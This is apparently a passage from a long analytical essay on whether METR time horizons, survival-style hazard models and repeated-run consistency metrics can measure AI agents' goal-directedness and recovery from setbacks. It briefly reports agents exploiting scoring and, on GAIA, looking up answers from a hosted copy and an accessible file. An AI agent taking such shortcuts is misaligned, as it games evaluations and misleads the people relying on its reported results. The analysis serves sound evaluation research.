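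METR also made a deliberately harder version of a task that asked for a fact from a collection of documents. The new version had meaningless file and folder names and a vaguer instruction about where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, so a horizon based on human time would predict a lower success rate for the agent, but o1's rose from 34% to 50%. The original instruction mentioned the "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report". The o1 agent often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely and found the document more often. So the agent did worse on the version that was easier for people because it met a small obstacle and didn't look for a way round it.

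*The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025) argues, more fundamentally, that time is a poor common unit for difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. The essay also questions whether horizons measure agency, since we can't usefully describe Isaac Newton's unusual productivity by giving his mind a time horizon. One commenter replied that AIs may have different limits from people, so a quantity that explains little about differences between people could still explain a lot about differences between AIs. Another compared the horizon to the scaling laws that relate a model's size to its prediction error, which are useful even without a theory of why they hold.

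The comparison with scaling laws is a reasonable defence of using the horizon for forecasting. It gives little support for treating the horizon as a measure of goal-directedness, because a number can rise predictably for years without anyone knowing which property is causing the rise.

The essay also criticises METR for using only precisely specified tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks that developers can most easily train models to do. Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly argues that mechanical scoring favours clearly defined tasks over messy real work, and cites data from inside OpenAI and Google as evidence that agents there manage much shorter tasks than the forecasts suggest. When the instructions state the target, the agent can also refer back to them after every setback, so the test provides little evidence about whether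 it would keep to one target over a long project in which nobody had written the target down.

### More than one way to lengthen a horizon

METR neither sets most of the perturbations nor counts them, so the horizon can't separate better recovery from fewer setbacks. Let q be the share of runs in which an agent meets a setback that would end the run unless it changed its approach, and r the share of those runs that it rescues. If the agent always succeeds when there is no such setback, its success rate is

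1 − q + qr.

Suppose that on two-hour tasks q is 60% and r is one in six, so the agent succeeds half the time and has a two-hour horizon. If its developer improves recovery until it rescues half of those runs, success rises to 70%. But success also reaches 70% if recovery stays the same and better knowledge or tools reduce the share of runs with a setback from 60% to 36%. If the steepness b stays at 1, the horizon becomes four hours and 40 minutes in both cases. Recovery has tripled in one and hasn't changed in the other. (Whether the shape of the curve could separate these cases is a question for hazard models, which describe how the risk of failure changes during a task.)

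Better knowledge can even make an agent's ability to recover harder to see. METR found that agents often guessed how to use an unfamiliar programming interface and read the instructions only after an error, although the task had told them where the instructions were. These runs show agents recovering from a mistake. An agent that read the instructions first would probably succeed more often, but its transcripts would show fewer recoveries.

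The results for GPT-5 suggest that its success depends a lot on the task, even among tasks of similar length. METR gives it a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. If random mishaps and the agent's response to them decided most runs, we would expect more mixed results. These results look more like those of an agent that has the skills for some tasks and lacks them for others, though an agent that always gives up at the same obstacle would produce them too.

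METR's results for its human testers show how easily a time horizon can mix persistence with skill. When METR calculated the testers' horizon in the same way as for models, it got about an hour and a half, although it was paying them for up to eight hours per task. METR thinks this figure is artificially low. Some testers lacked the right expertise, but others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom, and the payment scheme encouraged them to quit early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Partly for this reason, METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates task lengths. But when an agent gives up early, METR counts that as a failure like any other. An agent's horizon therefore depends partly on its persistence, but we can't tell from the number how much.

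The horizon also does not identify the agent's own target, because it is based on whether the agent meets the targets METR sets. Human reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent has exploited the scoring, and how they count those runs can change the horizon.

### Beyond 16 hours

Horizons have grown from minutes to hours. Nguyen and Fithian give about four minutes for GPT-4, while METR's figures for 2026 include about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR added the Mythos result, the last on the original plot, on 8 May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

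The task suite has too few hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and an accurate 50% horizon needs many tasks that the agent completes about half the time. In the worked example, where b was 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed in about 67% of runs on eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon in 80%. On ten such tasks, doubling the horizon would add roughly one success. METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite in January and said it expected to make more changes to keep up with growing capabilities.

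The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and tasks that are more open-ended. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

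Longer, more open-ended tasks should be closer to the projects Soares had in mind, with more unforeseen obstacles. But the poor results don't show that the agents lacked persistence. An agent could revise an evaluation for a week, fix every error it noticed and still produce something useless because it can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

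## Whether horizon curves can reveal recovery within a task

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and an agent has a 5% chance of going off course at each one. If it can never get back on course, it succeeds only by making no errors, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If an off-course agent instead has a 50% chance of recovering at each step, the share of agents on course soon settles at the level where recoveries balance new errors, and about 91% are on course at the end. Nearly all of them have made errors along the way, and the average agent has gone off course four or five times.

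An agent that never recovers can also score 91%, but only if its error rate is near 0.1% per step, about a fiftieth of the first agent's. The same score can therefore come from persistence or from accuracy, as with time horizons.

However, the two agents score differently on tasks of other lengths.

| Steps in the task | Recovers from half of errors per step | Never recovers, rarely errs |
|---|---|---|
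| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 39% |

The accurate agent's rare errors add up as tasks get longer, while the other agent's errors don't. So the shape of a success curve might reveal recovery even though a single score can't, and several people have tried to read METR's curves this way. This inference works in the example because each step is equally hard in short and long tasks, which isn't guaranteed for METR's tasks.

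### Constant hazard

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Its central quantity is the hazard, which for an agent is the chance of fatal failure in the next stretch of a task, given none so far. A hazard can rise over time, as it does for a car part that wears out, or fall, as it does for a baby that has survived its first weeks. It is constant for a radioactive atom, because an atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more or less likely to decay in the next minute than a new one.

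Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents are like the atom. If h is an agent's 50% horizon and t is the time a task takes people, then its success rate is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a horizon of 100 minutes succeeds at 50% of 100-minute tasks, 25% of 200-minute tasks and 12.5% of 300-minute tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

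The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each of three equal stretches of a task, it has a 51% chance of getting through all three, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data. The measured ratio also depends on how METR fits its curves. METR (2026) found in March that a penalty term in its regression had made every curve slightly too shallow and had generally lowered the 80% horizons.

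We would expect a constant hazard if a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord therefore took the good fit as indirect evidence that tasks have this structure and that current agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

This conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent can recover often and still have a constant hazard. A model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by adding a third state to the 100-step example, so that a run can be on course, off course or irreversibly failed. At each step, 3% of the runs on course go off course and 5% of those off course fail irreversibly. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are on course if none recover, compared with about 60% if a quarter of the off-course runs recover at each step.

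After about the first dozen steps, the share of these recovering runs that is on course falls by a constant 0.46% per step. An agent that never recovers but makes a fatal error on 0.46% of its steps would have nearly the same curve from then on. So a constant hazard measures how often an agent makes errors it doesn't recover from, but not how often it recovers.

Ord also noticed that the curve for METR's human testers didn't fit the model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate should have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting subtasks they had got wrong. But he also pointed out that the curve combined people of different ability. If each person has a constant hazard but some have a higher one than others, the group's success rate falls more slowly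 than a constant hazard predicts. In a footnote he added that mixing easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on an agent's curve.

### Declining hazard

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a more general curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve is a standard tool of survival analysis, and we can write it as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

Here k sets the shape of the curve and is unrelated to the k in pass^k. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard declines as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The table shows the effect of k for three agents that all have a 50% horizon of 100 minutes. Its last column gives the chance that an agent gets through a second 100 minutes after getting through the first.

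| k | Success at 10 minutes | Success at 400 minutes | Second 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 6% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 20% | 70% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 31% | 82% |

Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and for people, at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no lower, so their hazard didn't decline any faster.

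Hamilton took the values below 1 as a sign that agents succeed by "overcoming issues over time", and the lower human value as a sign that people correct errors better. He compared this to cancer in large animals. A blue whale has a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells. Agents may also need better error correction to complete very long tasks.

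This reading is natural because the recovering agent's success rate in the 100-step example falls over the first few steps and then stays level, and anyone who read that curve as a survival curve would see a declining hazard. The hazard might also decline in real work, since an agent that has spent hours on a program has learned how the code is organised and may have written tests that catch its later mistakes before they do harm.

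Ord changed his mind because of Hamilton's results. In February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was convinced because every model had a k significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6. A better fit alone wouldn't have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. A low, human-like k would produce that pattern, yet the model's estimated k was close to that of other models.

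The Weibull curve doesn't fit METR's data any better than METR's own curve. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. The two curves nearly coincide at moderate success rates but differ greatly for very easy tasks. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve, and he called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimated that distinguishing the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has 228. Even the middle of the curve is uncertain for recent models. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) did not know whether the true 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

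METR's curve also has a declining hazard whenever its steepness b is 1 or less. With b at 1 and a two-hour horizon, an agent succeeds at half of two-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. If we treat these lengths as stages of one task, an agent that gets through the first two hours has a two-in-three chance of getting through the next two. So which curve we choose matters less here than whether we can use either one to describe stages of a single task.

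### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, rather than following agents through a task. It also doesn't show when a failed run went wrong. Hamilton acknowledged part of the problem when he wrote that length and difficulty are so closely linked in METR's data that he could only speak of "task time/difficulty".

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this makes it impossible to infer a declining hazard from the curve. Suppose half of all tasks, at every length, are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. Its hazard is constant within every task, so it gets neither better nor worse as it works. The combined success rates are as follows:

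| Length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 0.1% | 36.5% |

By the second hour, the agent has failed nearly all of the hard tasks, and almost all the remaining successes are on easy ones. The hazard therefore appears to fall sharply to someone who sees only the last column, where the agent has a 50% chance of getting through the first hour and an 82% chance of getting through the second if it survives the first.

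Demographers have known about this effect for decades. The frailest members of a population tend to die first, which leaves a hardier group behind. Zhao works out what this means for horizon curves. If b is 1 or less, some mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant hazards reproduces METR's curve exactly. More generally, if every task has a Weibull hazard with the same k and the tasks differ only in difficulty, a curve with steepness b is compatible with any k greater than or equal to b. A curve with b = 0.8 could come from tasks in which the hazard declines (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). Measuring the curve more precisely can't distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same curve.

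Hamilton's estimates are lower limits for the same reason. If the fitted value is 0.6, the k within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard could still be constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty, and a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton and Ord took as evidence of a declining hazard.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can make a hazard appear to decline, but it can't make a constant hazard appear to rise. A sufficiently steep curve is therefore more informative than a shallow one. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports such a curve, in which reliability falls faster with task length than a constant error rate implies. If its long tasks were no harder per minute than its short ones, this would be evidence of a rising hazard. The paper attributes the result to positive correlation between errors at different steps, but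 correlation alone doesn't have this effect. If 5% of steps fail and the failures cluster in the same runs, more runs have no failures. With perfect clustering, 95% of 100-step runs would succeed, compared with 0.6% if failures were independent. Early errors would have to raise the overall rate of later ones to make long tasks disproportionately hard.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, treated METR's tasks like exam questions, each with its own difficulty, and found that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute on tasks chosen at random, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. The mix of tasks in the suite can therefore widen the gap between an agent's 80% and 50% horizons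 without any change in the agent, which makes it harder to infer recovery from that gap.

Moss's figures are probably too extreme. Moss originally claimed that METR's 80% horizons describe tasks of average difficulty, but withdrew this after people from METR explained that its curve is fitted to all the tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. For many tasks, METR only has estimates of the human times, and the statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the times as differences in difficulty. The statistician had heard that in some cases where METR had both an estimate and a measurement, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

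Nguyen and Fithian found the same kind of variation with a model that gives each task its own difficulty and lets related tasks share part of theirs. When they allowed for this variation and for a bend in the relation between human time and difficulty, they predicted success on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's method did. They didn't study what happens within a task, but their results, like Moss's, show that the variation Zhao's objection depends on is present in METR's data.

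Differences between tasks can also mislead people about individual runs. Wang and colleagues point to research on predicting, partway through a run, whether the agent will fail. When researchers pool runs from many tasks, the predictions seem to work, but almost every comparison behind the score is between runs of different tasks. Within one task, predictions made early in a run are hardly better than chance, because the predictors have mostly learned which tasks are hard.

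### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once gives information that the curve lacks. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds at half of the one-hour tasks. In two attempts at each, it succeeds both times on 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, it would succeed both times on only 25% of them, so the higher rate shows that the tasks differ in difficulty.

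The agent's success rate on two-hour tasks is also 41%, because with a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as completing a two-hour task once. If the hazard declines, the second hour of a long task is safer than another first hour, so two one-hour runs are as hard as a single run of more than two hours. If the hazard rises, they are as hard as a single run of less than two hours.

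Zhao turns this into a formula. In the model where tasks share a k and differ in difficulty, the total hazard over a task grows in proportion to t^k, and r runs of a task carry r times the total hazard of one. A single run carries that much when the task is longer by a factor of r^(1/k). If pass^r(t) is the probability that r runs of a t-minute task all succeed, then

pass^r(t) = S(r^(1/k) t).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes. The task length at which two runs both succeed half the time is then 100 divided by 2^(1/k), which is about 42 minutes if k is 0.8, 50 minutes if k is 1 and 71 minutes if k is 2. Agents with these three values of k can have identical single-run curves, but an evaluator could tell them apart by running each task twice.

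Close agreement between runs points to a rising hazard because it shows how much the tasks differ, and differences between tasks flatten the combined curve. If the tasks differ a lot and the combined curve still falls as steeply as METR's does, success on each task must fall more steeply with length than the combined curve suggests. In the extreme case, where the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, a second run adds no difficulty and k is infinite.

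Nguyen and Fithian found that when one AI attempted the same task repeatedly in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if success depended only on task length and runs were otherwise independent. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon show the same pattern.

### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the formula to METR's two public sets of results, an older one and a newer, larger one, which share 155 tasks. Zhao reports 1/k, so a value above one means a declining hazard and a value below one means a rising hazard.

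No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above one in any of the main analyses, so even repeated runs provide no evidence that hazards decline within tasks. As Zhao notes, this does not rule out a decline, and many of the intervals are wide enough to allow one.

Zhao's other main result concerns frontier models, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Runs that METR launched together might succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared server problem, which would make k look too high. Zhao therefore also compared only runs from different batches, groups started at least an hour apart. In the older data, the intervals for k were entirely below one for all five frontier models.

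| Model (older data) | 1/k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |

Taken at face value, these figures imply the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord concluded. For o3 and GPT-5, the single-run curve already implied this, because its estimated b was slightly above 1.

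The newer data are less clear. Only five of the ten frontier models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those had intervals entirely below one. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten models did. But the result depended on where the human times came from. No interval was entirely below one when the analysis used only tasks for which METR had timed people (ten models) or only tasks with estimated times (six models). Splitting the data widens the intervals because fewer tasks remain, but the estimates also changed. Across all the models Zhao could analyse, the median 1/k was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for estimated ones.

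Zhao suggests two possible causes, random errors in the human times and differences in the mix of tasks, but hasn't confirmed either. Random errors tend to push 1/k up, which could explain the high value for estimated tasks, but they don't obviously explain why 1/k was also higher for timed tasks, where the errors should be smaller.

These results depend on assumptions that we can't verify with METR's data. One is that runs of the same task are independent once we know how hard the task is, at least across batches. Zhao's test for leftover correlation was weak, detecting a modest simulated correlation of 0.1 only 5–13% of the time. But correlation alone would have to be much larger to raise an estimate of 1/k to one, at least 0.57 for the frontier models in the older data. Another assumption is that METR's choice of which tasks to run more often was unrelated to their difficulty. Zhao also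 didn't correct for the large number of intervals, so a few could fall entirely above or below one by chance.

The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length. Zhao's method needs this assumption, but Nguyen and Fithian's model doesn't, because it lets the spread in difficulty change with length. Finally, METR's curve must have the right shape. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, which seems to contradict METR's shape, but this mainly affects AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It is less of a problem for the strongest AIs, where METR's curve and Nguyen and Fithian's improved curves nearly coincide. Zhao tried fitting a curve without assuming its shape, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be informative.

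The paper is a single-author preprint. Its author states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. The central formula has a one-line proof that any statistician can check. The reanalysis involves many more choices, and nobody seems to have replicated it independently, so the estimates for particular models deserve less confidence than the objection to inferring recovery from the curve.

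### Two readings of a rising hazard

Even if the estimates are correct, a k above 1 can have two explanations. The first is that the hazard really rises as an agent works through a task. This would happen if errors compounded, for instance because an agent built later work on an early mistake it had not noticed. Agents would then be recovering poorly, and getting worse at it the longer they worked.

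This reading assumes that a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR never observes one task at two lengths, so its data can't show whether this is true. There is good reason to doubt it, because the first hour of an eight-hour programming project may consist of reading code and making plans, whereas a one-hour task has to end with a working program.

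Without the prefix assumption, a k above 1 means only that a task's chance of failure grows faster than in proportion to its human time. Difficulty for the agent may grow faster than human time. Human time may also only loosely predict which tasks an agent has the skills for. If an agent can solve some tasks every time and others never, its runs on each task will have the same outcome and the estimated k will be high, even though its hazard doesn't change during any run.

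The size of the estimates makes the second reading more plausible. For GPT-5, a 1/k of 0.30 means that if the model succeeds at a task 90% of the time, it would succeed only about 36% of the time at a version twice as long. With a constant hazard, it would succeed 81% of the time. Compounding errors might cause such a steep drop, but uneven skills would also explain the estimate, and in that case we couldn't tell from a high k whether the model recovers from setbacks.

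To choose between the readings, experimenters need to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests cutting long tasks into nested parts, so that an agent attempts the first hour, then the first two hours, then the first four, with several runs of each. Experimenters could also insert errors at known points, as some step-by-step studies already do, and see whether the agent recovers. Measuring goal-directedness requires these inserted errors, because nested tasks alone would show how the hazard changes but not how many errors the agent had made and corrected.

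## Consistency over repeated trials

Zhao used repeated runs to learn how much METR's tasks differ in difficulty. Most evaluators instead repeat runs because customers want to know whether an agent that booked a flight today will book one tomorrow. Since a goal-directed system keeps reaching the same outcome, agreement between runs might seem to measure goal-directedness.

### All runs or any run

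Pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, is easily confused with pass@k, the probability that at least one of them does. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, report both for Agent S3, a GPT-5-based agent that operates a desktop computer. It succeeded at least once in ten runs (pass@10) on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten runs (pass^10) on only about 36%. Pass@k is useful to someone who can check ten attempts and keep the best, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. The travel office needs pass^k because it can't buy ten tickets and keep one.

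An evaluator runs a task n times, gets c successes, and estimates pass^k as the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because an overestimate of the success rate raises the square by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

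The evaluator then averages over tasks, and the result depends on how the failures are spread across them. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of their runs. The first succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest, so its pass^8 is (1 + 0.6^8)/2, or about 51%. Pass@8 is above 99.9% for both.

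As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails. This makes it useful for deciding which tasks to hand over, but poor for comparing a script with an agent that re-plans. A set of recorded scripts that always works on half of the tasks and always fails on the others has a pass^8 of 50%, while a re-planning agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of about 17%. The agent scores lower because it fails occasionally on each task, even though it may get round most of the obstacles it meets and the scripts get round none.

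### Agreement that includes failure

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton wanted a measure of consistency that didn't depend on ability. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task on which every run succeeds contributes 1, one with 80% success contributes 0.36, and one with 50% success contributes 0.

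A task on which every run fails also contributes 1, so an agent that always fails at everything counts as perfectly consistent. The group intended this. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its users can identify those tasks and avoid giving them to it, but they can't plan around failures that occur on different tasks each time.

The formula doesn't fully separate consistency from ability, though. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs can score 0, but one that succeeds in a sixth of them can't score below 0.44, because most of its runs have the same result, failure. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the group's results, the agent with the lowest accuracy of the 15 (16.7%) has the fifth-highest outcome consistency (0.80). An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest outcome consistency (0.55).

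A small number of runs also raises the scores. Five tosses of a fair coin can't split evenly, and on average they score 0.2, so an agent whose results were pure chance would look slightly consistent. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task on which the runs weren't unanimous, so outcome-consistency figures from the preprint aren't comparable with the current ones.

The main difficulty with using outcome consistency to measure goal-directedness is that an agent can fail a task in many different ways. One agent might fail every time because it always buys the cheapest fare, while another might book the wrong date on the first run, the wrong city on the second and nothing on the third. Both have an outcome consistency of 1, because the score measures whether the runs received the same grade, not whether they ended in the same state.

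### The same outcome by different actions

Outcome consistency does not measure how the agent reached the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separately, as trajectory consistency, in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The second compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the length of the longer sequence.

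Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, and on the next run it tests first, then reads and edits. The two runs contain the same types of action in the same proportions, so the first version gives 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, deleting the test from the end and inserting it at the beginning. Each sequence has three actions, so the second version gives one third.

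The group's overall consistency index gives equal weight to outcome consistency, trajectory consistency and resource consistency. Trajectory consistency is the average of its two versions, and resource consistency falls as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs. An agent therefore scores lower if it reaches the same outcome through different actions or with different amounts of resources.

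This conflicts with the behavioural definition, on which a goal-directed system keeps the outcome the same by changing its actions. If the airline keeps redesigning its website and the travel office's agent books the flight every time, the agent's outcome consistency is 1. But because it has to take a different route through each new layout, its trajectory consistency might be 0.6 and its resource consistency 0.7, which would give it an index of 0.77. The recorded script, which fails in exactly the same way every time, has an index of 1.

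Varied paths are not a reliable sign of goal-directedness either. An agent may read three files in a different order each time for no reason, and a strongly goal-directed agent may repeat the same few steps when nothing gets in its way. The weakest agent on the Princeton tracker has the lowest trajectory consistency of all 15 on both versions, but high outcome consistency. Its runs usually fail, so reaching the same grade through varied actions only superficially resembles convergence. Better evidence would be continued success after a known disturbance forces the agent to change its actions, which neither score nor their average can show.

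Rabanser and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They write that an agent that explores several paths may cope better with unexpected obstacles than one that follows a rigid plan, and they suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the index when users value that flexibility. They include it because an agent's work is easier to audit, and its changes easier to reverse, if the agent works the same way each time. The index is reasonable for that purpose, but training agents to maximise it could make them less goal-directed.

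### The Princeton results

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent acts as a customer-service representative who talks to customers and changes their bookings. The group used only 26 of these 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

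They set the temperature to zero where they could, but left reasoning models at the default because users can't change it. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each next word is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one.

Outcome consistency was low to modest throughout, and newer models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents were much more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order. The researchers concluded that reliability would require more stable planning as well as better choices of action. This follows if reliability includes working the same way each time. If we only want to know whether an agent reaches its target, the order of its actions matters only when it affects the result.

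Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. If so, some of the inconsistency comes from having several ways to reach a goal, which a goal-directed system needs. The formula may also explain part of the result, because it scores consistent failure highly and smaller models tend to fail more often. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare large and small models on tasks where both usually succeed.

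On GAIA's harder tasks, most models became less consistent in the resources they used. The effect was stronger for Gemini and many Claude models, which took many more actions on hard tasks, a strategy the researchers call "try harder". Taking more actions on a hard task looks roughly like persistence, but the agent might also be repeating itself without making progress. In either case, the extra actions can lower the agent's consistency index.

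The group also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers. In many cases, an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy, and the answers were also in a file it could access. The group blocked access to both before the final version of the study. An agent that looks up the answer will give the same correct answer every time, so near-perfect consistency can come from a shortcut that avoids all the intended obstacles.

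### What varies between runs

A repeated run starts from the same instruction in the same environment. With the temperature at zero, most of the remaining variation comes from rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, which depend on factors such as how many other requests the server is handling. These differences usually have no effect, but occasionally one changes a word in the model's output, which changes the agent's action and takes it to a different web page from the previous run.

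Repeated runs therefore contain some perturbations, but these are small and accidental, and nobody records when they occur. None is comparable to an airline redesigning its website. The Princeton group's tests with injected faults are more informative here because the group chose the disturbance.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked for the sources of the variation by running each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, three times. For three smaller models, they removed the randomness in word choice and made the arithmetic independent of other requests on the server. They then also gave the agent one high-level plan to reuse in every run, which made it a little more like a script. The table shows pass^3 in each case.

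| Model | Normal | Randomness removed | Fixed plan as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Removing the randomness helped two models and hurt the third, but it didn't make any of them fully repeatable. If every run had been identical, pass^3 would have equalled the single-run success rate, but for UI-TARS it was below the single-run rate of 29.0%. Some of the variation must therefore have come from the environment or from remaining randomness. Keeping the plan fixed didn't consistently help either, which suggests that a more stable path doesn't necessarily lead to more stable outcomes. These were weak agents, however, and a strong agent with a good plan might behave differently. In a separate test, two rounds of refining a plan raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude Sonnet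 4.6's fell slightly.

The researchers also made cosmetic changes to the environment that didn't affect the task. They compared three normal runs with a set of one normal run and two runs in altered environments. Pass^3 was lower in the mixed set, falling from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude and from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, and barely changed for Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5. Only the result for Claude was statistically significant. Even so, it suggests that three runs in the same environment can make an agent look more dependable than it is, since cosmetic changes should have little effect on an agent that is firmly directed at its goal.

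Ambiguous instructions were another source of variation. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to make the criteria for success explicit, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. If someone asks the travel office for "the best flight on Tuesday", an agent might look for the cheapest flight in one run and the fastest in the next. It could pursue each goal with great persistence and still have poor outcome consistency. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the agent was weakly goal-directed in any one run.

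The researchers used the scoring program to write the clearer instructions, which may also have made the tasks easier. GPT-5's success rate for single runs rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. One way to allow for this is to measure the share of successful runs that came from tasks the agent solved all three times. That share rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude, but stayed at about 70% for Kimi. So clearer instructions probably made two of the three agents more consistent, not just more successful.

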